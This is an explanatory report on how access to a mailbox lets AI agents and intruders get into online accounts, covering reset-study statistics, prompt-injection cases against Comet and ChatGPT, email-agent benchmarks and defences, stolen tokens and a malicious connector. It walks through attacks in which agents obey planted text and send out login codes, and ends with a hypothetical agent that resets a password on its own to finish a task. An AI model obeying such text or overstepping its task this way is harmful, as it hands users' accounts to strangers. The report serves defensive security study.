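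For an account that needs only a password, the ban makes little difference to a mailbox reader. It bars the service from accepting an emailed code at login, but the service can still accept one from anybody who clicks "forgot password". In the notation above, the account is still protected by "P or E". NIST can reasonably allow this because people who have lost their only password need some way back in, and a notice gives the owner a chance to object. The notice is a much weaker safeguard if it goes to the mailbox the intruder is already reading, a problem that NIST addresses with rules covered in a later section.

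The two rules cover different procedures, so they do not contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile as a judgement of how far to trust email, because an intruder can use whichever procedure is easier.

### What a mailbox reader still needs

Access to the mailbox doesn't automatically give access to every account that depends on it. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker already knows the username and personal details such as a date of birth, and they leave out checks on the user's device and location. The expressions above are based on the same assumptions, so an intrusion that should succeed according to them can fail in practice.

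A mailbox reader first has to know which accounts exist, but the senders of the user's mail reveal many of them. Even if a service gives the same reply in step 1 of the reset whether or not an account exists, this offers little protection, because the mailbox reader can enter the address and see whether an email arrives. However, Krause and colleagues found some resets that required several identifiers, such as an email address and a phone number.

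Someone also has to request the reset email, either an agent with a browser tool or an outsider who fills in the shop's form. An agent could also read a link that the user requested for a legitimate reason. Login codes are usually a step further away, because many services send one only after someone enters the correct password, so a mailbox reader would have to reset the password first. OWASP recommends that services limit repeated requests and use CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that are hard for software. Krause and colleagues encountered a CAPTCHA at 16 of the 109 sites where they reset a password.

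Some services also check the circumstances of a login, such as the network address, location, time of day and mouse movements. NIST classes these signals as additional controls rather than authenticators because they aren't necessarily secret. These checks can stop an outsider who opens a stolen link on an unfamiliar computer in another country.

Whether a password reset gets the agent into the account depends on how the service responds to a suspicious login. When Krause and colleagues logged in to the 96 sites with a form for changing passwords, 19 sites asked for an extra code sent by email and two asked for one sent by text message. An agent that can read the mailbox can get the emailed code the same way it got the reset link. An agent working in the user's own browser may not trigger a check at all, because it shares the user's device, network address and location.

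## How many services can be entered through email alone

According to Wang and colleagues, in autumn 2024 someone who could read a user's email could get into the user's accounts on 44 of 49 major websites if the user hadn't turned on a second factor, and on 6 of 33 if the user had. Several teams have measured this by opening their own accounts and pretending to have lost a password or phone. Their percentages look similar but often measure different things.

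### Measurements before 2025

Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key*, started in 2017 from the 500 websites with the most traffic. They managed to open accounts at 245 of them, and 239 of those had a way to recover a lost password. The team narrowed these down in stages:

- 232 sites (97.1%) used email somewhere in recovery, in some cases together with another proof such as a security question.
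- 213 sites (89.1%) let a person reset the password with email and nothing else.
- 201 sites (84.1%) also let a mailbox reader find out the username, because it was the email address or because the site would email it.
- 194 sites (81.1%) met all these conditions and did not challenge a login from an unfamiliar place.

The team logged in to 239 sites from the same computer every day for a week. Three weeks later they logged in again, apparently from another country and with a different browser and operating system. Only 14 of the sites blocked them or asked for more proof of identity.

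The 81.1% figure is the best estimate here of the share of accounts that someone with access to the mailbox could have entered. It applies to accounts without a second factor. The team found 35 sites that offered a second factor, but still counted them as open because it was off by default and few people seemed to use it.

The paper's introduction and conclusion give another figure, 92.5%, for sites that rely on email to reset passwords. That would be 221 sites, which matches none of the paper's counts. The introduction attributes the gap between 92.5% and 81.1% to unknown usernames and blocked logins, but in the detailed results those two obstacles account for the drop from 89.1% to 81.1%. The 92.5% is probably left over from an earlier count, so 89.1% is the figure to use.

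Li, Chen and colleagues' *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, a longer version of the paper, reports another check of the same sites in April 2019. Recovery worked as before at 198 of the 239 sites, and the number that accepted email alone had grown.

In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when users lose their second factor. They first read the help pages of 1,303 sites that offered a second factor. The most common advice was to contact support (491 sites) or use a backup code (451), while 321 sites gave no public advice. Only 49 mentioned a backup email address.

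In August and September 2022, the researchers opened accounts at 71 of these sites and turned on a second factor. A week later they tried to log in without it. If a site offered no automatic way back in, they wrote to support, saying they had lost a backpack with their phone in it. They got back into 37 accounts (52.1%). That figure covers every successful recovery, although Wang and colleagues cite it as the share that email alone could recover. Access to the mailbox was enough for 26 accounts (36.6% of the 71), including the six where email was the second factor. For ten others, the researchers also had to answer questions about the account, such as when they had created it.

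The 36.6% figure measures how often email could replace the second factor when the researchers still had their passwords. An intruder without the password would also need the site to reset it by email, so the figure doesn't show how many accounts could be entered through email alone.

Most of the successful requests took only a few messages from the registered address, which an agent with permission to send mail could also write. There was little in the help pages to indicate that support staff will remove a second factor based on an email, so a user who reads them may not realise it.

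The team picked 16 of the 71 sites by hand, mostly for unusual features, so the sample was not random. But Amft and colleagues report that *Adventures in Recovery Land*, a similar test of 78 services and apps, had about the same overall success rate.

### Fifty major websites in late 2024

Wang and colleagues tested passwords, second factors and resets together, which the earlier teams had not done. Between August and October 2024, they examined ten sites each in shopping, social media, entertainment and travel, and five each in email and financial services. At each site they logged in, reset the password, turned on a second factor if the site offered one, and then repeated the login and reset. A second researcher did the same work independently.

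Of the 50 sites, 49 let users log in with a single factor and 33 offered a second factor. Only one required a second factor from the start. The table shows how many sites an intruder with one kind of access could enter, including by resetting passwords.

| What the intruder has | Second factor off (49 sites) | Second factor on (33 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 48 | 0 |
| Mailbox | 44 | 6 |
| Codes sent by text or voice call | 31 | 9 |
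| Passkey | 15 | 10 |
| Authenticator app | 4 | 2 |

With the second factor off, access to the mailbox was enough to enter 39 of the 44 sites. Only eight of the 44 accepted an emailed code or link at the ordinary login, and the other 36 required a password reset. Of the five sites that email alone did not open, three required a code sent to the phone, one accepted either a phone code or an app code, and one required the answer to a security question as well as access to the mailbox.

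With a second factor turned on, an intruder who had only the mailbox could still get into six of the 33 sites. Those six let the user reset the password by email alone, as 18 sites did in total, and also accepted an emailed code as the second factor, as 12 did. An intruder who had only the password was stopped at all 33.

The other 12 sites that reset the password by email alone still required an app code or a text message after the reset. Another 12 of the 33 required two factors before resetting a password.

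Wang and colleagues' best-known result is that two-factor login was no stronger than one factor at 12 of the 33 sites (36.4%). The 12 include every site where an app code, email or a phone code was enough by itself, so the figure overstates the risk from an agent that reads only email. Such an agent could enter six of them, while the other six needed a code sent to the phone.

Going by the access rules that Wang and colleagues list, an agent that can read text messages as well as email could get into 25 of the 33 sites. An intruder who has the phone itself, with its passkeys, authenticator app and email, can get into all 33.

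With the second factor off, 15 of the 50 sites accepted a passkey. All 15 could also be entered through email, so passkeys made less difference than their technical strength would suggest. None of the 50 sites relied on passkeys alone.

Fourteen sites offered both passkeys and a second factor. Ten treated a passkey as a complete login, while four also required another proof of identity. With the second factor on, email alone was enough to get into only one of the 14. At these sites, a user who wants to keep out an agent with access to their email therefore gains more from turning on the second factor than from adding a passkey.

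Seventeen of the 50 sites offered no second factor. A user who turned one on wherever possible would still have left between 18 and 23 of the 50 accounts open to anyone who could read their email. The exact number depends on which sites the five exceptions were, which is uncertain.

The numbers are small enough that one site more or less would move the two-factor result by three percentage points, and any of the sites may have changed its rules since 2024.

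### Studies published since August 2025

*Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, tested account recovery at 22 popular services that support a second factor and found at least one security issue in every service. That result isn't comparable with the 44 of 49, because the 15 weaknesses it lists range from serious flaws to a missing activity log, and it does not report how many services could be entered through email alone.

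The study is more useful for the kinds of failure it describes. Some services did not ask for the second factor during recovery. Others skipped it if the request came from a device the user had logged in from before, which would help an agent working in the user's own browser. Some let users recover the account without choosing a new password, so the old one kept working. One example of poor practice was a recovery link or code that stayed valid for a week.

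Krause and colleagues' study of password changes and resets appeared in August 2026, but its tests ran from September 2024 to February 2025. After a reset, 64 of 109 sites notified the user. The other 45 would have sent the owner no notification, even if the intruder had not tampered with the inbox. The team did not count the sites where email alone was enough for a reset.

Two passkey studies from 2026 also don't measure how many services can be entered through email alone. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* surveyed the 100,000 most popular sites for passkey support. *The State of Passkeys*, by Jannett, Mayer and colleagues, tested 103 sites with passkey support and found critical flaws in how 18 of them process passkeys.

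Whoever controls a company's domain can redirect its incoming email, including reset links for other accounts, so the security of domain registrars, the companies through which people register web addresses, matters a great deal. In *Domijn*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026) tested ten registrars popular for Dutch domains in late 2024 and early 2025. All ten offered app codes, but only two required a second factor. If a customer lost the app, seven sent them to support, two relied on recovery codes and one sent a text message. The researchers also phoned four registrars, claiming that a reset email had not arrived, and none let them in. They did not measure what someone who received the email could do.

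### What the samples leave out

All of these samples include few banks, so the overall figures probably overstate the share of banks that can be entered through email alone. Li and colleagues could not open accounts at most online banks because they were not customers. At the six financial sites they tested, email alone was never enough to reset the password. Wang and colleagues included five financial sites, all ones where a team member already had an account.

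The same is probably true of services that ask for a contract, payment or proof of identity, which most of the teams avoided. Krause and colleagues excluded 291 of the 402 highest-ranked sites for these and other reasons. A company that has seen a customer's passport can ask for it again. Of the 71 sites that Amft and colleagues tested, 13 refused access without identifying documents.

The studies also leave out small sites, which probably biases the results in the opposite direction. A second factor was available at 66% of Wang and colleagues' 50 sites, but at only 42.3% of the 208 popular sites studied by Gavazzi, Kirda and colleagues (2023), though the 2023 study's earlier date may explain part of that gap. Passkeys are also more common on popular sites, according to *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*. Eight of the 14 sites that challenged Li and colleagues' suspicious logins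 were among the 30 most visited. A small shop or a hobby forum is therefore likely to be easier to enter through email than the sites in these studies.

Wang and colleagues left out hidden risk checks because a tester usually cannot tell whether a site has them. According to *There's More Than Just Login Protection*, Amazon, Google and LinkedIn run such checks during account recovery as well as at login, and may ask for more proof or block a recovery request that looks suspicious. The figure of 44 out of 49 is therefore too high for an outsider who opens a stolen link on an unfamiliar computer, but it may be about right for an agent in the user's own browser.

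The studies also barely cover accounts opened with "Sign in with Google" or a similar button, though 136 of Li and colleagues' 239 sites offered one. Such an account may have no password of its own to reset. Access for someone reading the mailbox would then depend on whether the site lets them create a password by email, so it is unclear whether this omission makes the figures too high or too low.

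## How outsiders steer an agent through the text it reads

A person with no access to a mailbox can use prompt injection to make the owner's AI agent fetch them a reset link or login code from it.

### Three conditions for a theft

An outsider needs three things:

1. Their text must reach the agent, for example in an email, on a web page or in a shared conversation.
2. The agent must be able to read the mailbox, through a token or a browser that is logged in to Gmail.
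3. Some channel must carry the code or link out, such as an outgoing email, a public comment or a request to a website.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and a stranger has sent a message telling the assistant to forward them the shop's latest password-reset email. If the model obeys and the assistant can send mail without the user's approval, the stranger gets the reset link.

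The theft requires a stranger's message, access to message bodies, and a way to send data out. Without the stranger's message, nobody has told the assistant to send the link. If the assistant can't read message bodies, it may obey the stranger but has no link to forward. If it can read mail but can't send, post or open web pages, it can only repeat the link in its answer to the user.

The third condition covers web browsing as well as sending email. When an agent opens a web page, the site's owner receives the web address it requested, which can contain data, so an agent that can browse can send data out even if it can't send mail. It may not need to send the code to the outsider, since it could enter the code on the service's own login page.

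For an email agent, the first two conditions usually occur together, because the mailbox that holds the codes also receives messages from strangers. A user who wants help with incoming mail can't easily remove either one, so the remaining option is to remove the channel. With a browser agent, the user can remove the second condition by logging out of Gmail.

Even with all three in place, the model may ignore the outsider's text. The success rates below measure how often it doesn't.

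### The login code that Comet posted on Reddit

In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, got a competing browser to take a login code from Gmail and publish it. The competitor was Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, which has an assistant that can read pages and operate the browser. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe what happened:

1. The user opened a Reddit post. One of the comments contained instructions for an AI assistant.
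2. The user clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet passed text from the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the assistant followed the comment.
3. The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
4. It started a login at Perplexity with that address, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
5. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
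6. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

The user did nothing more after clicking the button. The address and the code were enough to log in, so whoever wrote the comment could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

Comet read the mailbox through the user's logged-in session and had no Gmail token.

The login code's short expiry time gave little protection here, because the assistant requested the code itself and read it as soon as it arrived. The attacker only had to be watching the Reddit thread. They didn't need to know the victim's name or email address in advance, since the attack would work on anyone who asked Comet to summarise that page while logged in to the right accounts.

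This case meets all three conditions: the comment, the open Gmail session and the public reply. Chaikin and Sahib question whether a browser needs access to the user's email to summarise a Reddit page.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and released a first fix, which Brave tested the next day and found incomplete. On 11 August, Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its last test before publication, on 13 August, suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave later added that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

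Brave records no reply from Perplexity beyond the acknowledgement and the fixes. Brave had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was developing a similar assistant, but its repeated retests make its account fairly detailed. Chaikin and Sahib show that the theft was possible but not how reliably it worked, because they give no success rate.

### An earlier audit of the same browser

Perplexity already knew that web pages could steer Comet into Gmail. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published by Trail of Bits in February 2026, describes the April 2025 audit.

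The auditors built five working attacks that each sent emails from the user's Gmail account to a server the attacker controlled, after the user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker had prepared. The auditors didn't single out login codes or reset links, but an attack that copies emails would copy any code or link in them.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same article that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's attack still worked three months after the audit. Both can be true if Perplexity blocked only the attacks Trail of Bits had shown it and left the three conditions in place.

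A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. Trail of Bits found that one of its attacks stopped working after a trivial change in wording. A company that had tested only the reworded version would have concluded that Comet could resist the attack.

Among its recommendations, Trail of Bits advises makers to give an agent only the permissions it needs for its main job.

### Gmail data taken through ChatGPT

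ChatGPT reads Gmail through a connector, so the two known cases involving it don't depend on a logged-in browser.

The security company Radware found the first in 2025, in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode for long research tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that a single crafted email from an outsider was enough to make the agent leak data from the inbox, if the user had connected Gmail and asked for research that also drew on the web. The user didn't have to click anything in the email. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Radware found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, and OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September, about two weeks before Radware published.

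Check Point, another security company, published the second case on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments with no direct internet access. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), a summary of Check Point's report of the same name, explains that containers from different accounts shared an internal service that delivered software packages. That service unintentionally let the containers communicate, so an attacker's ChatGPT session could exchange messages with a victim's.

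The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session, for example through a shared conversation or a customised version of ChatGPT (Mynavi News). When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also carried out the attacker's hidden command (eSecurity Planet, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*). In Check Point's demonstration, the command retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account.

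The victim's only clue was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which could make an attentive user suspicious but appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

OpenAI responded by shutting down the shared service, which removed the channel (the third condition), and the attack no longer works. The shutdown didn't make the model any better at recognising an outsider's instructions, and OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, according to eSecurity Planet. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check Point's warning that other AI platforms may have similar weaknesses.

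Closing channels works only if the agent's maker knows about all of them. A few months earlier, Check Point Research had found a different channel in the same part of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path from the supposedly isolated containers to the public internet, through which one malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files.

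Radware's and Check Point's demonstrations both accessed mail that the connector could read, which would include any reset links. Neither demonstration is reported to have taken a login code or used one to enter an account.

### Tests on 63 email agents

These cases show what was possible in two products at particular times. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks succeed across many email agents. The study's attacker knows only the victim's email address and can do nothing but email it.

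Older attacks mostly use explicit instructions to make the agent drop its task and do something else. Wu and colleagues instead wrote emails with forged context that makes a harmful action look routine, so the agent carries it out as part of the user's task.

The first experiment consisted of 480 controlled trials on agents built with four common software frameworks and six language models. The trials covered four kinds of harm: forwarding private mail, sending phishing messages to the user's contacts, giving the user a false answer, and deleting mail or flooding the drafts folder. The new method succeeded in 353 trials (73.54%). For forwarding private mail, the closest of the four to stealing a reset link, it succeeded in 92 of 120 (76.67%).

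The new method succeeded a little over twice as often as the best older method Wu and colleagues tested, which reached 33.13%. They contrast the new method's success rate with a range of 4.58% to 8.13% for older methods, but that range covers only the four simplest ones, which use fixed templates, and leaves out the five stronger ones they also tested.

The attack succeeded against every model tested, from 57.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant, to 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2, the least resistant. The rates may differ for the newer models that their makers have since released.

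The team then tested 63 working applications found on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. These tests covered only the theft of private mail. The team ran 378 tests with Gmail, combining each application with each of the six models, and another 492 with one model, GPT-5.2, and up to ten email services. The attack eventually succeeded in all 870 tests.

In each test, the researchers kept trying emails until one worked. This took an average of 1.84 attempts in the first group and 1.89 in the second, so a single attempt succeeded a little over half the time. A real attacker could also keep trying, since sending another email takes little effort. The 870 tests seem to count the 63 combinations of Gmail and GPT-5.2 twice, since they appear in both groups with the same number of attempts. That would leave 807 different combinations.

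The 63 applications don't represent the Gmail connections that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer in their own assistants. Some used those companies' models, but with different software around them. Of the 63, 57 carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations, but Wu and colleagues count them among the successes too, so it is unclear how much protection the confirmation gave.

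Wu and colleagues reported their findings to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four frameworks. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. The team withheld the identifiers because the vendors had not fixed the flaws when the paper came out, so users can't look up whether their agent is affected.

### What the 63-agent study implies for login codes

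In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agents stole made-up billing emails that were already in the mailbox. The tests didn't include login codes or reset links.

The results probably apply fairly well to reset links. To steal the billing messages, an agent had to search the mailbox for a certain kind of email and send it to an outsider, and it would find and forward a reset email in the same way. An attacker who had requested the reset would also know which sender to look for.

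Attackers are less certain to obtain login codes, partly because the codes expire quickly. The researchers gave an agent five minutes by default to process the malicious email, and some services' codes last no longer than that. Models may also be less likely to comply with an email that asks for a security code than with one that asks for an old bill, the kind of request other studies have tested.

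### Which defences stopped the attack

Wu and colleagues repeated the 480 trials with a series of defences:

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 480 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.5% |
| Four general methods of warning the model or marking email text as untrusted | 342 to 350 | 71.3% to 72.9% |
| Three detectors that use a language model to look for suspicious emails | 334 to 341 | 69.6% to 71.0% |
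| A specific warning against the kind of false claim used in the attack | 291 | 60.6% |
| AlignmentCheck | 180 | 37.5% |
| Progent | 128 | 26.7% |
| The team's own mailbox check | 0 | 0% |

Warnings and detectors barely helped. They rely on a model to judge whether an email is suspicious, and Wu and colleagues had written their attack emails to look like ordinary business. Conventional filters did no better. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged between 6 and 11 of 120 attack emails. Screening incoming text is therefore a weak way to remove the first condition.

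The defences that examine what the agent is about to do were much more effective. AlignmentCheck reviews the agent's reasoning and proposed action for signs that it has departed from the user's task. Progent limits which tools the agent may use for a task and what inputs it may give them. Both still let through actions that seemed to fit the task.

The team's own defence first compares the email's claims about the mailbox with the email provider's records. It then checks whether the proposed action's tool, recipient and scope fit the user's request. It stopped the attack in all 480 trials, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.8%.

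However, the team designed this defence against its own attack. An email with a different pretext might make no claim about the mailbox that could be checked, so the defence would depend on its second step. That step is probably more useful for preventing the theft of a reset link, since a request to summarise the morning's mail gives the agent no reason to write to a stranger.

### Tests that include a security code

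*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, simulates workplaces, bank accounts and other settings in which an agent carries out a user's task while an outsider tries to divert it through text it reads. In one attack, the outsider tries to get the agent to find the user's Facebook security code in the inbox and email it to them. The benchmark pairs this goal with each of the 40 user tasks in its office setting, which makes 40 of its 629 security tests.

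Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was as sensitive as emailing an authentication code. Against the best agents of the time, attacks of all kinds succeeded in less than 25% of tests.

In newer tests across all of AgentDojo's goals, an undefended agent did worse, though the attacks were different. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 50.7% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with one. These averages don't show how often the security-code attack works today.

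*ClawSafety* (2026) also suggests that models are wary of such requests. When an email openly asked for credentials or login codes, the agent flagged it immediately, even if it came from a trusted sender. The researchers did get other malicious emails past the agent after several redesigns.

An agent's refusal of an open request is therefore only limited evidence that it is safe. The low success rate for codes in AgentDojo comes from attacks that stated their goal plainly, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that agents are much easier to mislead when the goal looks like routine work. None of these studies measured how often forged context gets a login code out of a real inbox.

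In at least one simulated case, an agent forwarded a Google 2-Step Verification code. This happened in a copy of Gmail, one of more than 50 online services that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced for testing agents in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. Across the whole platform, attacks hidden in what the agent read or used succeeded in 55.7% of tests on agents built with Google's development kit. They succeeded in over 25% of tests even on Claude Code, the most resistant agent. The team had refined these attacks in advance, so a careless attacker would succeed less often.

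Chen and colleagues also found that agents were easier to mislead in Gmail and other communication services than in financial services such as PayPal. If a financial service resets passwords by email, an agent may refuse to make a suspicious payment but still hand over the email that lets someone else log in and make it.

Some agents in the same tests carried out a harmful action and refused it afterwards. The user may be able to undo the damage from a deleted file or a draft, but an outsider who has received a login code can use it until it expires.

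Most of these tests use simulated mail, but *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) used a real Gmail test account. The researchers connected the account, along with chat services and a small cryptocurrency wallet, to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers or servers. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models, and 10.7% to 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Fifty of the 169 attacks came by email. No attack specifically targeted a login code, but one of the five goals was to send the outsider a summary of the inbox, which could include a newly arrived code.

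AgentDojo also offers some evidence on removing the third condition. In one experiment, the agent had to choose its tools before reading any outside text and could use no others afterwards. An agent asked to summarise mail, for example, would choose the tool for reading it and could not send anything. This restriction reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

The method can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the tests. This limit applies to an assistant that answers the user's mail, because it has to be able to send email.

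## Stolen tokens, dishonest connectors and agents that exceed their task

Instead of planting text for an agent to read, an attacker can steal the token the agent uses. The developer of a connector can also copy the mail that passes through the connector. Even without an attacker, an agent can use a login code because it needs one to finish its task.

### Why a stolen token works

An ordinary Google token works for anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies one can read the mailbox from another computer without a password or second factor. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* cites NIST's warning that long-lived bearer tokens don't prove the identity of the person or service using them.

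A refresh token is much more useful to a thief than an access token, which lasts only about an hour. To use a refresh token, the thief must also impersonate the application, which requires its client ID and, if it runs on a company's servers, a secret that Google issued to the company. An intruder who can copy the tokens from those servers may well find the secret too.

A company that connects AI tools to other services holds tokens for all its customers, because its software has to work while they are away. Someone who breaks into the company's systems can therefore get into many mailboxes, while someone who breaks into one person's computer gets only that person's tokens. Customers have no way to check how well the company protects the tokens.

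Criminals already collect such credentials in bulk. According to Biometric Update, Google's threat researchers found a server where an attacker had gathered more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services, and had a dashboard for sorting and checking them. Attackers have also begun to search the configuration files of AI development tools, and the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. Buyers of these accounts mostly want free use of expensive models. The article doesn't mention Gmail tokens, but a thief who searches an agent's files for one kind of credential can easily take any others stored there.

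### The theft from Salesloft's Drift

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen tokens to read Gmail accounts that businesses had connected to Drift, an AI chat tool from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers also link Drift to other systems such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott, says Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. TechRadar's *Google warns Salesloft Drift attack may have compromised Workspace accounts* dates the theft to August, when the intruders are known to have used the tokens. If they had the tokens by June, these still worked more than a month later.

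Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 9 August, the same intruder used tokens for a separate feature, Drift Email, to access mail in what Google calls "a very small number" of Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts set up to work with Drift, not to other mailboxes at the same company.

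The account owners had little chance of noticing, because the intruder didn't need to log in as them or touch their computers. There was also no flaw in Google's own systems for Google to find. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesloft indicated at the time that customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection were unaffected. Google confirmed the Gmail access on 28 August, 19 days after it happened. It then revoked the Drift Email tokens, switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace, and notified the administrators of the affected accounts. It also told all Drift customers to treat every token they had stored with Drift as potentially stolen.

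Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After copying the Salesforce data, the intruder searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Someone with that aim would also have good reason to look for reset links in a mailbox. Google hasn't reported what the intruder read in Gmail or whether it included any reset links or login codes.

Drift's chat model played no part in the theft. The safeguards described so far for agents, such as asking the user before sending an email, would have made no difference, because the intruder used the tokens directly and bypassed the software that applies them.

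### Remus Stealer's Gmail feature

Malware on the user's computer can also give a thief access to the mailbox. Remus Stealer is an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and browser data from an infected computer and sends them to criminals. It runs on Windows and first appeared on a Russian-language forum in February 2026, according to The Blaze's *Malware developer claims latest product can now hack into private Gmail accounts* (2026).

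In November 2026, its developer began advertising a new feature for customers who pay $1,000 a month. The developer promised a searchable copy of the victim's Gmail inbox, including emailed login codes, and claimed that access would continue after the victim changed the password and ended all sessions. The developer called this a Gmail "zero-day", meaning a flaw that Google didn't know about.

These were a seller's claims. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, relayed them on 9 November after questioning the developer and a customer. The customer backed up the developer but supplied no evidence, such as the time of a password change. According to Mynavi News, Hudson Rock confirmed that Remus had a feature for reading mail, but not how it worked or whether it could survive a thorough clean-up. Cybernews was still waiting for a reply from Google when it published *Google’s “zero-day”*.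 Google later told Cybernews, in a statement quoted by The Blaze, that "There is no Gmail or Google vulnerability at play here", and added that users could end the access by removing the malware and revoking their active sessions.

Two independent analyses then supported Google. The security company Gen published one on 24 November (Krejsa and Rubín, *Exposing the Gmail “Zero-Day” Behind Remus Stealer’s Email Interception Feature*). The other was by the malware analysts Invoke RE, according to TecnoAndroid's *Malware Remus ruba le email di Gmail con una finta Google Sheets*. Both found that Remus installs a malicious Chrome extension named "Google Sheets". Every minute, the extension checks up to ten logged-in Gmail accounts for unread mail and sends the attackers the sender, subject and text (Lee, *Remus Malware Hides in a Fake "Google Sheets" Extension*). Checking that often is enough to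 catch most login codes before they expire.

The advertisement was therefore half true. The extension loses access when the user's session ends, but it stays in the browser and starts reading again if the user signs back in there (Arntz, 2026, *Malware steals Gmail messages using a fake Google Sheets extension*). An owner who changes the password and then signs back in using the infected browser gives the attackers access to the mailbox again.

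The extension reads mail through the browser's logged-in session, as a browser agent does, so it probably won't appear in the Google Account's list of linked apps, though it does appear in Chrome's list of extensions. According to Mynavi News, the people who use Remus mainly target cryptocurrency services and YouTube accounts. None of these reports documents a specific case in which someone used a code taken by the extension to get into an account.

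### What a dishonest connector can copy

A connector handles the full text of every message it fetches or sends. It could send a copy of each message to its developer, and nothing in the conversation would reveal this to the model or the user. A Gmail connector that holds the token can also fetch mail that the agent never requested.

This happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI agents send messages through Postmark, an email service for businesses. The security company Koi found that a software engineer in Paris had copied the code of Postmark's own connector and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. According to The Stack, Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet put its real connector on npm.

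The first fifteen versions did only what they were supposed to do. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of each email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The developer never answered Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, where the altered version had been available for about a week, according to Digitpatrox. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail after the deletion until their owners removed them.

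SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* specifies that the developer received a copy of every email sent through the connector, which is different from reading someone's inbox. For reset links, this is worse in one respect, because if a shop used the connector to send its customers' reset emails, the developer would receive working links to the accounts of people who had never connected an agent to anything. Koi lists password resets among the emails at risk, and Digitpatrox adds two-factor codes, but neither identifies a link or code that the developer received or used.

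It isn't clear how many people were affected. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. Assuming that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, it estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. This is a guess, as Koi acknowledges. ThaiCERT gives a total of only 1,643 downloads before the package was removed, and many downloads may have come from automated systems or people who only tried it out. Koi also sells a product that screens software of this kind.

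An email's recipients can't see a blind copy, but the sender can find it in the mail service's logs. Few people would look there without a reason. Koi found the change because it runs software that compares new versions of packages with old ones.

Anyone who had examined one of the first fifteen versions would have found nothing wrong. A Gmail connector that already has permission to read mail could also turn malicious in a later update. Copying messages to an outside server requires no new Gmail permission, so Google would have no reason to show the user another consent screen. A user who connects Gmail through the agent's own maker has to trust that company anyway, because its model reads the mail. A user who installs a connector from a public library must also trust its developer, whom they may know nothing about and who can change the software later.

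### When the agent goes further than the user meant

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to Gmail and a browser to download last month's invoice from an online shop. The site has logged the user out, and the agent doesn't have the password. The agent could stop and ask the user, or it could click "Forgot your password", open the reset email, choose a new password and download the invoice.

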